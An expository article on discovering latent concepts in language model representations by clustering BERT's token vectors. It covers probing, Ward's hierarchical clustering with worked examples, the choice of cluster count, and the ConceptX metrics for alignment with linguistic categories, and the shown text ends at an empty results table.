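# Discovering latent concepts in language model representations by clustering

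## What a latent concept is, and why researchers look for them by clustering

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and words that are alike in some respect tend to get similar vectors. A latent concept is a group of words whose vectors lie close together. Researchers find these groups with a clustering algorithm, which sorts the vectors by distance without any information about grammar or meaning. People then try to work out what the words in each group have in common. Most current work builds on *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022), which clustered about 210,000 word vectors from BERT, a model that Google published in 2018.

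### Tokens, layers and contextual representations

Language models split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Common words are usually one token, while rare words take several. For example, "disillusioned" is four tokens in BERT and two in GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. Analysts who want a single vector for a split word usually average the vectors of its tokens.

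Each token starts with a vector from the embedding layer. In BERT, this vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token that mixes in information from the other tokens in the sentence. The smaller standard BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 layers, so each use of a word produces 13 vectors, counting the one from the embedding layer. The vector for one use of a word at one layer is its contextual representation.

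*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), which uses clusters to explain individual predictions, illustrates this with the word "trump". It can be a verb ("to trump an argument"), a family name, or part of the name of a tower. A model that ignores capital letters receives the same token each time, and its embedding layer hardly distinguishes the three uses. In higher layers, the verb can end up among other verbs and the surname among other surnames. It therefore matters whether an analyst clusters word types or occurrences, because "trump" has only one position as a type (a dictionary item), while its occurrences (uses in particular sentences) can fall into several clusters.

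BERT is trained differently from the text-generating models that later became dominant, which affects what information its vectors contain. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia to recover a random 15 per cent of the tokens. They replaced most of these tokens with a blank marker and a tenth with a random token, and left a tenth unchanged. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Because a missing token can have text on either side, BERT's vectors draw on both sides. A GPT-style model is trained to predict the next token, so it can't use later tokens, and each vector draws only on the token itself and the text before it. In "Trump Tower", BERT's vector for "Trump" can reflect "Tower", but GPT's cannot. BERT is meant to be fine-tuned, or trained a little further, for tasks such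 as classifying reviews or finding answers in a passage, rather than for writing text.

### Probing and its limits

Researchers usually find out what such vectors contain by probing. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes an original model f, which produces a representation f_l(x) of the input x at layer l, and a small classifier g, the probe, which learns to predict some property z, such as part of speech, from that representation. The original model stays frozen while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts part of speech well on new examples, the analyst concludes that the layer contains information about it. Linear probes, the simplest kind, are still among the most widely used tools for reading concepts out of language models, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

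One problem is that the result depends on how powerful the probe is. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving probes a non-linguistic task. They randomly assigned each word type one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, so a probe could only solve the task by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. The representations came from ELMo, a slightly older model than BERT.

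| Probe (part of speech) | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes have about the same accuracy on the real tags. But the small network does almost as well when the tags are meaningless, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods for AI safety, likewise says that when selectivity is low, an analyst cannot tell whether the probe found the property or some spurious feature. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4).

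A probe also shows only that a property can be recovered from the vectors, not that the model uses it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, and so could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway. Clustering has the same limitation, because finding that two vectors lie close together doesn't prove that the model uses what they have in common. Settling the question takes an intervention, such as removing a concept from the representation and checking whether the output changes.

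Researchers turned to clustering because a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to have thought of the category beforehand. If a model groups words in a way that linguists have no tag for, nobody will build a probe to find it. Dalvi and colleagues add that the analyst's choice of categories introduces human bias and can make the interpretation misleading. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, make the same complaint about fixed lists of concepts. Their survey mostly covers a different remedy, in which a second language model writes free-text descriptions of a model's neurons, or of features that another network has learned to extract from them.

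### What counts as a concept

Dalvi and colleagues say they define a concept loosely, as "a group of words that are meaningful", that is, words connected by a linguistic relation of nearly any kind. Names of ice-hockey teams form a semantic concept, first-person singular verbs a morphological one (based on word form), words beginning with "anti" a lexical one, and words in a certain position in the sentence a syntactic one. Feldhus and Kopf adopt this definition in their survey.

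A cluster is therefore only a candidate concept. Clustering algorithms of this kind stop when they reach K groups, where K is a number the analyst picks, and they will return K groups from any data, including noise. A cluster becomes a concept, on this definition, when a person looks at its words in their sentences and can state what unites them. When nobody can, Dalvi and colleagues call the cluster uninterpretable, and they grant that BERT may have picked up a relation that people fail to see. That seems right, but the definition gives no way to tell such a relation from an accident of the algorithm.

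Later papers are less strict. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) call any cluster an "encoded concept", whether or not someone has recognised it. Their ConceptX framework compares clusters with existing categories automatically. Yu and colleagues use "latent concept" in the same way. This is practical, because nobody can read every cluster from every layer of several models. But when a paper mentions a thousand concepts in a layer, that number is the K the analyst chose, not a finding about the model.

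### Earlier work

Researchers knew before BERT that word vectors form meaningful groups. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple networks that gave each word one vector. The vector for "France" was close to the one for "Italy", and earlier work had found that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is nearest to "Queen". Words with the same ending could also be neighbours in parts of the space, so the vectors reflected form as well as meaning. The weakness was that all senses of a word, such as "die", had to share one vector.

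Contextual representations removed that restriction. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) examined how BERT represents word senses. Their tool fetched 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, ran them through BERT and plotted the word's vectors in two dimensions. For "die", the plot had three well-separated clusters, for the German article, the verb and the gaming piece. Within one cluster, the points were roughly ordered by how many people had died.

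A plot of one hand-picked word is suggestive at best, so they also ran a test. They averaged BERT's vectors for each known sense of a word and assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method had an F1 score of 71.1 out of 100 on word-sense disambiguation, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always guessing the most frequent sense. That beat the best published result at the time, but it was only about six points better than ignoring the sentence. The score did rise steadily from layer to layer, as one would expect if the improvement came from context.

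Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, moved from single words to whole collections by applying k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the vectors of all but the most frequent and the rarest words in 1,000 Wikipedia articles, in US Supreme Court opinions and in Amazon reviews. The clusters resembled the output of a topic model, a statistical method that sorts the words of a collection into themes. "Land" appeared in one BERT cluster with "arrived", "landing" and "departed", and in another with "property", "acres" and "estates". The topic model they used for comparison also had two clusters for "land", but it was a noun in both.

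The method gave consistently poor clusters for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that does better on most language tasks. One cluster contained only "game", "games" and "Game". Thompson and Mimno could not find a clear cause. GPT-2's final layer also gave poor clusters, but the reason is better understood. Its vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so distances between them carry little information about meaning. Clustering different layers of the same model can therefore give very different results.

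### What the unsupervised approach dropped

Also in 2020, two groups looked for categories inside these models with some supervision, and Dalvi and colleagues present their method as a departure from both.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, wanted the model's own categories without giving up the control that a probe allows. Their probe learns only a yes/no question, for example whether a phrase is a named entity. An ordinary linear probe would answer with P(yes | x) = σ(w·x), where x is the representation, w a vector of learned weights and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They replaced the single w with N weight vectors W₁ to W_N, with N = 32:

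P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢ·x))

Training optimises only the combined answer of the 32 Wᵢ. The data doesn't label which Wᵢ should respond to which phrase, so if one comes to specialise in people, that division must come from the representations. Each phrase belongs to the cluster of its highest-scoring Wᵢ.

Without extra training terms, the probe mostly lumped phrases together and used the equivalent of fewer than three classes on BERT. Adding two terms that push it to use many classes and to assign each phrase clearly to one raised this to about seven, but accuracy on the yes/no question fell from 96 to 88 per cent. The human labelling used the equivalent of nearly ten classes. Some of the probe's classes were familiar and others were not. ELMo had a clear class for persons. BERT grouped people with countries and nationalities, and kept dates separate. Both models grouped small numbers,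 up to about seven, with ordinals such as "first" and separated them from larger numbers.

Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, used a technique from computational neuroscience to measure how separable known categories are. They took words that were already labeled (with 33 part-of-speech tags, for instance, and 50 occurrences of each) and treated the cloud of vectors for each label as a manifold. They then estimated the capacity, α = P/N, where P is the number of manifolds that a flat boundary can still separate in N dimensions. Higher capacity means the categories are easier to separate. When they masked the word in BERT's input, capacity rose through the layers for words, parts of speech and entity types. When the word was visible, capacity for individual words fell from its peak at the embedding layer, as context blurred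 the boundaries between them. Because the method needs labeled categories, it cannot be used to find new ones.

Dalvi and colleagues clustered the raw vectors, without the yes/no task used by Michael and colleagues or the predefined labels used by Mamou and colleagues. They argue that any supervised task influences which concepts emerge, and that training a classifier again raises the question of how much the results depend on the probe's own power. Their discovery step trains no classifier that could memorise the answers.

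Michael and colleagues had already pointed out that plain clustering gives the analyst little control and that its results tend to follow whatever dominates the space, such as spelling or word sense. RoBERTa's "game, games, Game" cluster fits that objection. A yes/no task can also test a relation between two words, such as whether one is the subject of the other, but a cluster of single-word vectors has no obvious place for a relation. Sajjad and colleagues describe clustering and probing as complementary, which is probably fairest. A probe can look for a faint property that would never form its own cluster, and clustering can reveal a strong grouping that nobody had named.

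### The steps of the method

Papers differ in the details, but the work usually runs in this order:

1. Extract. The analyst runs a collection of sentences through the model and stores the vector of each word at the layer of interest.
2. Cluster. An algorithm sorts the vectors of that layer into K groups.
3. Match. A program tags the same words with existing categories, such as parts of speech, suffixes or dictionary classes, and checks whether nearly all the words in a cluster share one. Dalvi and colleagues put the bar at 90 per cent.
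4. Label. People read the words of a cluster in their sentences and name what unites them, if anything does. In some later studies a language model takes over this job.
5. Use. The labelled clusters become material for other work. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, searched BERT for the individual neurons most closely tied to one fine-grained concept, a class of personal names, and needed 19 of them, against 74 for the general category "person".

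## Extracting token representations and clustering them

Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 random sentences of English news, about 5 million tokens. They drew them from a 359-million-token collection of 2018 news distributed by WMT, a yearly machine-translation conference. Sajjad and colleagues drew the same number of sentences from the same collection for ConceptX. Both teams clustered only about one in twenty of these tokens, because their algorithm compares every pair of vectors and needs too much memory to cluster them all. The choice of tokens and the number of clusters limit what the clusters can show.

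### From sentences to vectors

Each sentence goes through the model once, and that single pass yields the vectors from every layer. The model's weights stay as they are.

The Moses tokenizer separates words from punctuation, and BERT's own tokenizer then breaks the rarer words into pieces. Dalvi and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces to get one vector for the word. Two words that share a piece therefore share part of their average, so in the embedding layer, where context has had no influence yet, they start out close together whatever they mean. They attribute many of the clusters in the lower layers, whose words have only a string of letters in common, to this splitting.

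When Yu and colleagues study models that classify whole sentences, they also collect the vector of the classification token, a marker in the input whose vector represents the whole sentence, and treat it as another word. A cluster can then contain words, sentences or both.

The analyst clusters each layer on its own. For BERT this gives 13 groupings of the same occurrences, and the cluster numbers in one layer don't correspond to those in the next. The published code, *Analyzing Latent Concept in Pre-trained Transformer Models*, tags the sentences with linguistic categories separately from the clustering, so the labels cannot influence the clusters.

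### Which occurrences to keep

The BERT paper and the ConceptX paper describe the frequency filter differently. In the BERT paper, Dalvi and colleagues write that they discarded words seen only once, closed-class words (the fixed set of grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "she") and "tokens with a frequency higher than 10", which left about 210,000 occurrences. In the ConceptX paper, Sajjad and colleagues write that they discarded words seen fewer than 10 times and kept at most 10 occurrences of every other word, which left about 25,000 word types in 10 contexts each, or 250,000 vectors.

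Taken literally, the BERT paper's filter keeps words that occur only 2 to 10 times, while ConceptX's filter keeps more common words. Only a word with exactly 10 occurrences would pass both. But Dalvi and colleagues may have meant that they discarded only the extra occurrences of frequent words. Annotators labeled some of their clusters as months of the year, and "January" must occur far more than 10 times in 250,000 news sentences.

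Later descriptions differ on whether the filter caps or deletes frequent words. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compare the 2022 filter to one that deletes them. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), which reimplements the method of Yu and colleagues, drops words seen fewer than 5 times and samples up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word. The extraction command in *Latent Concept Analysis*, the Qatar Computing Research Institute's code for the 2024 paper, takes a minimum frequency, a maximum frequency and a deletion frequency. Capping and deleting are therefore probably separate operations in the code, which would explain why the descriptions differ.

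It matters which one the researchers used, because rare words in news are often names. When Sajjad and colleagues drew a second sample of words seen 2 to 10 times, it contained many proper nouns. If the BERT paper's filter did delete every word seen more than 10 times, this would partly explain why so many of its clusters are narrow classes of names, such as places in Germany.

Without a cap on the number of vectors per word, a word like "said" would contribute thousands and could fill clusters by itself. With a cap of 10, any cluster of more than 10 vectors must contain at least two different words. ConceptX's 250,000 vectors, split into 1,000 clusters, average 250 per cluster, and a cluster of that size must contain at least 25 different words. The method therefore finds what different words have in common partly because the cap forces large clusters to mix words.

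The cap also means that the sample can miss some senses of a word. If 5 per cent of a word's uses have a certain sense, ten random occurrences will miss that sense with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. By comparison, the plot that separated three uses of "die" used 1,000 sentences for that one word. Because the cap also reduces the difference in frequency between common and rare words, the size of a cluster indicates how many different words it contains rather than how often they occur in text. Dalvi and colleagues also removed closed-class words, so no cluster of pronouns or prepositions could appear.

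Hawasly and colleagues measured what is lost by filtering words by frequency. They clustered vectors from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a text-generating model from Meta, with k-means, an algorithm that needs less computation and could handle the full data. They then repeated the clustering after removing words that occurred fewer than 5 times or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data.

| Llama-2-7B, layer 20 | Full data | Filtered data |
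| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters that match a part of speech (alignment) | 27.5% | 22.2% |
| Parts of speech that some cluster matches (coverage) | 55.6% | 28.9% |

Hawasly and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove much of the linguistic structure. But coverage probably fell partly because several part-of-speech tags, such as the one for determiners, consist of a few very frequent words, and no cluster can match a tag once the filter removes its words. The filter also shrinks the sample, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing particular words from the effect of having less data.

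### Ward's criterion

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering works from the bottom up. Every vector starts as a cluster of its own. At each step the algorithm merges the two clusters that are cheapest to merge, and it stops when K clusters remain. Dalvi and colleagues measure the cost with a criterion that Joe Ward published in 1963. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, write it as

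cost(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖²

where |A| is the number of points in cluster A, and ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖² is the squared Euclidean distance between the two means: subtract them number by number, square the differences and add them up. The formula has a plain meaning. Define the spread of a cluster as the sum of the squared distances of its points from their mean. A merger never reduces the total spread of all the clusters, and the cost is the amount by which it increases.

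Suppose the algorithm clusters five points on a line, at 0, 1, 5, 6 and 20. For two single points, the fraction is 1·1/(1+1) = ½, so merging them increases the within-cluster sum of squares by half their squared distance. The increase is ½ × 1² = 0.5 for 0 and 1, and the same for 5 and 6. The next smallest increase is ½ × 4² = 8, for 1 and 5. The algorithm therefore merges 0 with 1 and 5 with 6 in its first two steps.

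| Step | Merger | Cost | Clusters afterwards | Total spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | none | – | {0} {1} {5} {6} {20} | 0 |
| 1 | {0} with {1} | 0.5 | {0, 1} {5} {6} {20} | 0.5 |
| 2 | {5} with {6} | 0.5 | {0, 1} {5, 6} {20} | 1 |

With K = 3 the algorithm stops here. If it continued, it would have three possible mergers. The means of {0, 1} and {5, 6} are 0.5 and 5.5, so merging them would increase the within-cluster sum of squares by 2·2/4 × 5² = 25. Merging {5, 6} with {20} would increase it by 2·1/3 × 14.5², about 140, and merging {0, 1} with {20} would increase it by 2·1/3 × 19.5² = 253.5. The smallest increase, 25, is 50 times that of the previous step, which suggests that three is a natural number of clusters for these points. The arithmetic is the same for BERT's vectors, which have 768 numbers each instead of one.

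The fraction makes the merge criterion depend on cluster size as well as distance. The criterion is d²/2 for two single points at distance d, and 50d² for two clusters of 100 points whose means are the same distance apart. As a result, the algorithm tends to merge stray points and small groups early and keep large clusters apart.

The algorithm never undoes a merger, so it can miss the best grouping. For example, with the points 0, 4, 7 and 11 and K = 2, Ward's method first merges the closest pair, 4 and 7. It then adds 0 or 11 to that pair, and either choice gives a total spread of about 24.7. The grouping {0, 4} and {7, 11} has a spread of only 16, but the first merger rules it out. Murtagh and Legendre point out that finding the true optimum is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find it without a search that grows exponentially, so analysts use a good heuristic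 instead.

Murtagh and Legendre mainly warn that programs for Ward's method differ in the input they expect. Some expect squared distances, while others square the distances themselves, and giving plain distances to a program of the first kind can produce a very different result. The papers on latent concepts differ in the distance they report. The 2022 papers mention squared Euclidean distance, while Hawasly and colleagues report using Euclidean distance in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. This is probably only a difference in wording, because Murtagh and Legendre show that the two kinds of program give identical clusters when each receives the input it expects.

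### The tree and its siblings

The mergers form a tree in which each leaf is a single point and each merger is a node with two children. With n points, it takes n − 1 mergers to reach the single cluster at the top. To get K clusters, an analyst cuts the tree after n − K mergers. Cutting the same tree at another height gives a different K without running the algorithm again. Each cluster at a smaller K is either one of the clusters at a larger K or a union of several of them.

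Two clusters that merge with each other are siblings. Dalvi and colleagues found a pair of siblings in BERT that both consist of decimal numbers. One contains percentages, as in "2.4 percent", and the other contains sums of money, as in "2.4 million dollars". A part-of-speech tagger tags all of these as cardinal numbers, whereas the tree keeps the two groups separate and also shows that they are related. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a platform for labelling clusters, gives the example of neighbouring clusters of Hindu names and Muslim names that a person can join into one. Because siblings can share a broader concept, the people who labelled the clusters by hand looked at pairs of siblings as well as single clusters.

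A cluster may have no sibling at a given cut. In the example above, {0, 1} and {5, 6} are siblings when K = 3, but {20} has no sibling because it merges only later, with the cluster that contains the other four points.

Dalvi and colleagues take the two number clusters as a sign that BERT learns a hierarchy, first grouping decimals by form and then dividing them by meaning. The tree is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because Ward's method builds a tree from any set of points, including random ones. Two clusters become siblings when merging them increases within-cluster variance less than any other merger at that step. The percentages and sums of money do lie close together in BERT's final layer, and they are distinguishable, but the tree can't show whether the model treats "decimal number" as a category with two subtypes.

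### Why the samples are small

Ward's method, in its usual implementation, keeps a table of the distances between every pair of clusters and updates it after each merger. For n vectors, the full table has n² entries. With n = 200,000, that is 40 billion entries, which take 320 GB at 8 bytes each. The vectors themselves take only about 0.6 GB if each has 768 numbers stored in 4 bytes each.

Both 2022 papers put the memory for 200,000 vectors at about 400 GB, a little above this estimate. Hawasly and colleagues measured peak memory and found 450 GB for 245,000 vectors and 371 GB for 223,000. Both measurements are within 1 per cent of 8n² bytes if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes, so the table accounts for nearly all of the memory. One layer took 35,000 to 50,000 seconds of processor time, or roughly 10 to 14 hours.

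The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so storing half the table would be enough. But memory grows with the square of the number of vectors. A full table for all 5 million tokens would take 200 terabytes, and half would still take 100.

Sajjad and colleagues considered compressing the vectors with principal component analysis, which replaces the 768 numbers in each vector with a smaller set that keeps most of the variation. They decided against it because it might lose information. It also would not have solved the memory problem, since the size of the table depends only on the number of vectors. Dalvi and colleagues mention other rules for choosing which clusters to merge, such as the average distance between members, but note that these make their own assumptions about noise and the structure of the space.

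The computation required is still an obstacle. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) compared algorithms for finding recurring terms without labels and found that bottom-up methods recovered terms better than k-means but scaled poorly. To find concepts in larger samples, researchers have turned to k-means, learned codebooks (as in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, 2026), and the Leaders algorithm, which condenses the data before clustering it.

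### Choosing the number of clusters

Dalvi and colleagues set K = 1,000 by trial, aiming to avoid both under-clustering (many clusters of more than 1,000 tokens) and over-clustering (many clusters with fewer than five word types). Two standard methods for choosing K had not given them reliable results, and Sajjad and colleagues explain why.

The elbow method chooses K by plotting the total spread against K and finding a bend in the curve. The spread always falls as K rises, so a low spread alone doesn't show that K is a good choice. For the five points above, the spread is 257.2 with one cluster, 26 with two, 1 with three, 0.5 with four and 0 with five. The curve falls steeply until K = 3 and is nearly flat afterwards, so three is the elbow. The curve for the language models had no bend and kept falling until many clusters had fewer than five words.

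Such tiny clusters also inflate the agreement with linguistic categories. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only "good" and "great". Both words are adjectives, so the cluster counts as a match for "adjective", although two words are hardly evidence of a concept. If every occurrence had its own cluster, every cluster would match some part of speech perfectly. An analyst therefore can't choose K by maximizing this agreement.

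The silhouette method scores each point by comparing a, its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, with b, its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), which is close to 1 when a is much smaller than b. For the point 1 in the three-cluster solution, a is 1 and b is 4.5, so the score is 0.78. A point alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The average score over the five points is 0.64 for three clusters and 0.62 for two, so three clusters is the slightly better choice.

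For the language models, the silhouette score was best at K = 10. With 250,000 vectors, that gives an average of 25,000 per cluster, which is too coarse to separate percentages from sums of money. Sajjad and colleagues treat this as a failure of the silhouette method for their purpose. The result also suggests that the vectors don't fall into a thousand well-separated clusters. At K = 1,000, many neighbouring clusters probably blend into each other, and the boundaries between them depend on where the analyst stopped merging.

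Sajjad and colleagues then tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and also settled on 1,000, though they acknowledged it may not be optimal. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) tested the same two methods and again found no reliable pattern. They considered values from 600 to 1,000 balanced and chose 600. Hawasly and colleagues also used 600. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* used 400 in its version of Yu and colleagues' method.

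### The checks on K and on the sample

Sajjad and colleagues checked whether their results depended on these choices. They repeated the comparison with linguistic categories using 600 clusters instead of 1,000, and the trends across layers remained largely the same. The trends were also similar on the second sample from the news collection, which contained words seen 2 to 10 times. There were slight differences for WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words into broad classes of meaning, and LIWC, a set of word lists from psychology, which they attributed to the proper nouns. Durrani and colleagues ran all their experiments with both 600 and 1,000 clusters and also found consistent patterns.

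The second sample is the more informative check because it has a different vocabulary and its filter is close to a literal reading of the one in the BERT paper, so the confusion over the two filters probably doesn't affect the broad trends across layers.

The check with 600 clusters is only partly independent of the result with 1,000. On the same vectors, Ward's method gets from 1,000 clusters to 600 through 400 more mergers. These can involve at most 800 of the original clusters, so at least 200 of the 600 are unchanged and the rest are combinations of the original ones. Agreement between the two results shows that the exact number of clusters is not critical between 600 and 1,000, but it provides little evidence about K = 10, which the silhouette method preferred.

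Both checks also compare curves rather than the clusters themselves. For each linguistic category, Sajjad and colleagues plot the number of matching clusters in each layer, scaled so that different categories fit on one plot. Two runs can produce the same curve from clusters with quite different members. A stricter test would split each word's occurrences in half, cluster the two halves separately and count how many clusters appear in both.

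Both samples come from English news of a single year, so a cluster of ice-hockey teams may reflect the newspapers as much as BERT. Neither check includes a control for chance matches, such as clusters of the same sizes filled with random words. Hewitt and Liang used random tags as a similar control for probes. Neither check tries a different clustering algorithm either. Hawasly and colleagues later ran k-means and Ward's method on the same vectors from fine-tuned BERT models, and k-means produced a larger share of clusters that matched a linguistic category.

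## Matching clusters to linguistic and semantic categories

ConceptX compares 84,000 clusters (1,000 from each of 12 layers in seven models) with categories that linguists, psychologists and dictionary makers had already drawn up. Sajjad and colleagues call these categories human-defined concepts. ConceptX then measures the percentage of each model's clusters that fit some existing category. That percentage depends a good deal on which categories are included and what counts as a match.

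### The categories

The simplest categories are lexical, meaning they depend only on a word's spelling or its place in the sentence. An n-gram category contains words that share a string of letters, such as "ace", and an affix category contains words that share a beginning or ending, such as the "-er" in "bigger". Casing categories contain words in title case ("Paris") or upper case ("EU"), and two position categories contain the first and last words of sentences.

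N-gram categories don't come from a fixed list. In the BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues labeled each cluster with the string that most of its words shared, choosing the longer string in a tie and ignoring single letters. Because the category comes from the cluster itself, a match is easier to get than with a list fixed in advance.

The part-of-speech tags come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-tagged English text. It has 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. The word tags are fairly fine-grained, with separate tags for comparative adjectives such as "greener" and "taller", plural nouns, and past-tense verbs. The 73 semantic tags come from the Parallel Meaning Bank and describe what kind of thing a word refers to. For example, "Paris" is tagged as a geopolitical entity and "Parisian" as a geopolitical origin.

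Two schemes cover syntax. Chunking divides a sentence into short phrases. Each word's tag gives the phrase type and whether the word opens or continues the phrase, so 11 phrase types give 22 tags. The word "the" in "the US" opens a noun phrase. CCG supertags, from a theory called combinatory categorial grammar, are much finer, with 1,272 tags. Each one specifies what a word combines with and what the combination produces. The "in" of "in the US" has the tag PP/NP because it combines with a noun phrase on its right to form a prepositional phrase.

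The last group consists of word lists. WordNet's broad classes include man-made objects and verbs of thinking. LIWC has lists for subjects such as religion, work and causation. Some BERT clusters matched these lists closely, including a cluster of religious words and another of words for parts of the face.

### Tagging the text

A program can identify the lexical categories directly from the text. For the WordNet and LIWC categories, Dalvi and colleagues looked words up in the lexicon without considering the sentence, so "bat" gets the same classes in a report about wildlife and in one about baseball.

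The other four schemes depend on context, so both teams trained BERT-based classifiers on hand-tagged text and ran them over the news sentences. Sajjad and colleagues report accuracies of 96.7 per cent for parts of speech, 96.2 for semantic tags, 96.9 for chunking and 94.9 for CCG. Accuracy was probably lower on the clustered news words. The ConceptX sample has at most ten occurrences of each word, so uncommon words, which are harder to tag, make up a much larger share of it than of ordinary text.

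Most of these errors do not push a cluster below the threshold. A cluster of 20 occurrences of plural nouns still reaches 90 per cent if the tagger mislabels two of them. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 4 per cent, such a cluster would miss the threshold about 4 times in 100.

### Alignment

Dalvi and colleagues count a cluster as aligned with a category if 90 per cent of the cluster's tokens have that tag. If c is the cluster, z the category and |c ∩ z| the number of the cluster's members that belong to z, the condition is

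|c ∩ z| / |c| ≥ θ, with θ = 0.90

A layer's alignment is the share of its clusters that meet this condition for at least one category. Sajjad and colleagues average the alignment over a model's layers to get one number for the model.

The condition above divides the overlap by |c|, the size of the cluster, but the formula in the ConceptX paper divides it by J, which the paper defines as the total number of words in the human category. For a cluster of 20 words, 19 of them nouns, and a vocabulary with 8,000 nouns, the condition above gives 19/20 = 0.95, while the paper's formula gives 19/8,000, or about 0.002.

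- Dividing by the cluster's size gives 19/20 = 0.95, so the cluster matches "noun".
- Dividing by the category's size gives 19/8,000, or about 0.002, so it does not.

Under the printed formula, a cluster would need 7,200 different nouns to match the noun category, but the average ConceptX cluster has only 250 vectors. The formula is too lenient for small categories. A cluster with the names of all 12 months and 500 unrelated words would score 12/12 = 1 and count as a perfect match for "month".

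The version that Sajjad and colleagues published in conference proceedings has the same formula. This is almost certainly a notation error, since the formula could not have produced the published percentages. Their example of a cluster containing "good" and "great", which matches "adjective", also works only if the divisor is the cluster's size. Durrani and colleagues reuse the formula but define J as the size of the concept they are trying to match, which solves the problem when that concept is the cluster. Hawasly and colleagues explicitly divide by the cluster's size, and anyone who reimplements ConceptX from the paper should do the same.

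The definitions also differ in that the ConceptX formula compares sets of unique words, while the BERT study counts tokens. Suppose a cluster contains ten nouns that occur once each and ten occurrences of "said". Nouns make up 10 of its 11 unique words, or 91 per cent, which is a match, but only half of its 20 tokens.

Later studies raised the threshold to 95 per cent. Durrani and colleagues and Hawasly and colleagues both say that their patterns held at higher and lower values. The choice of threshold also seems to matter little for program code. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the method to the code model CodeBERT and counted the distinct syntactic tags that its clusters matched at several thresholds. The count stayed at 36 for one version of the model and fell from 27 to 23 for the most sensitive version.

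### Coverage and the combined score

Alignment alone can reward a useless clustering. If every one of 600 clusters contained only singular nouns, alignment with parts of speech would be 100 per cent, although the clusters would distinguish no other part of speech. Hawasly and colleagues therefore added coverage, the share of human categories that at least one cluster matches. They combine the two as a plain average:

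score = ½ × (matched clusters / all clusters) + ½ × (matched categories / all categories)

They use θ = 0.95 and consider only clusters with more than five different words. On this measure, their clustering of Llama-2-7B scores 0.41 with the full data and 0.25 after the frequency filter. The reported coverage figures are consistent with the clusters matching 25 of 45 part-of-speech tags with the full data and 13 after filtering.

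Averaging alignment and coverage doesn't fully solve the problem. With 45 tags, a clustering that contains only singular nouns has an alignment of 100 per cent and a coverage of 2 per cent, so its average is 0.51, higher than Llama-2's. Reporting the two numbers separately is more informative.

Coverage is also a weaker requirement than its name suggests. Like alignment, it divides by the size of the cluster, so a single cluster of six plural nouns is enough to cover "plural noun", even if the thousands of other plural nouns are scattered through mixed clusters. Neither alignment nor coverage measures what share of a category's words are in clusters that match it.

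The number of clusters also limits coverage. If each occurrence has one supertag, a cluster can match at most one supertag at the 95 per cent level, so with 600 clusters and 1,272 supertags, coverage can't exceed 47 per cent. Hawasly and colleagues measured coverage of 22 to 26 per cent in the last layer of a BERT model fine-tuned on CCG. They attribute the low figure to the intricacy of the tags, but the limit on the number of clusters is probably also part of the reason.

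### Results for seven models

Sajjad and colleagues compared seven models from around 2019, all much smaller than current ones. Two of them, mBERT and XLM-R, were multilingual. The table shows the share of clusters that matched any category, averaged over the layers, and the share that matched a part of speech or a semantic tag. The "coarse" columns show a second comparison, in which they merged related tags.

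| Model | Any category | Any, coarse | Part of speech | Part of speech, coarse | Semantic tag | Semantic tag, coarse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
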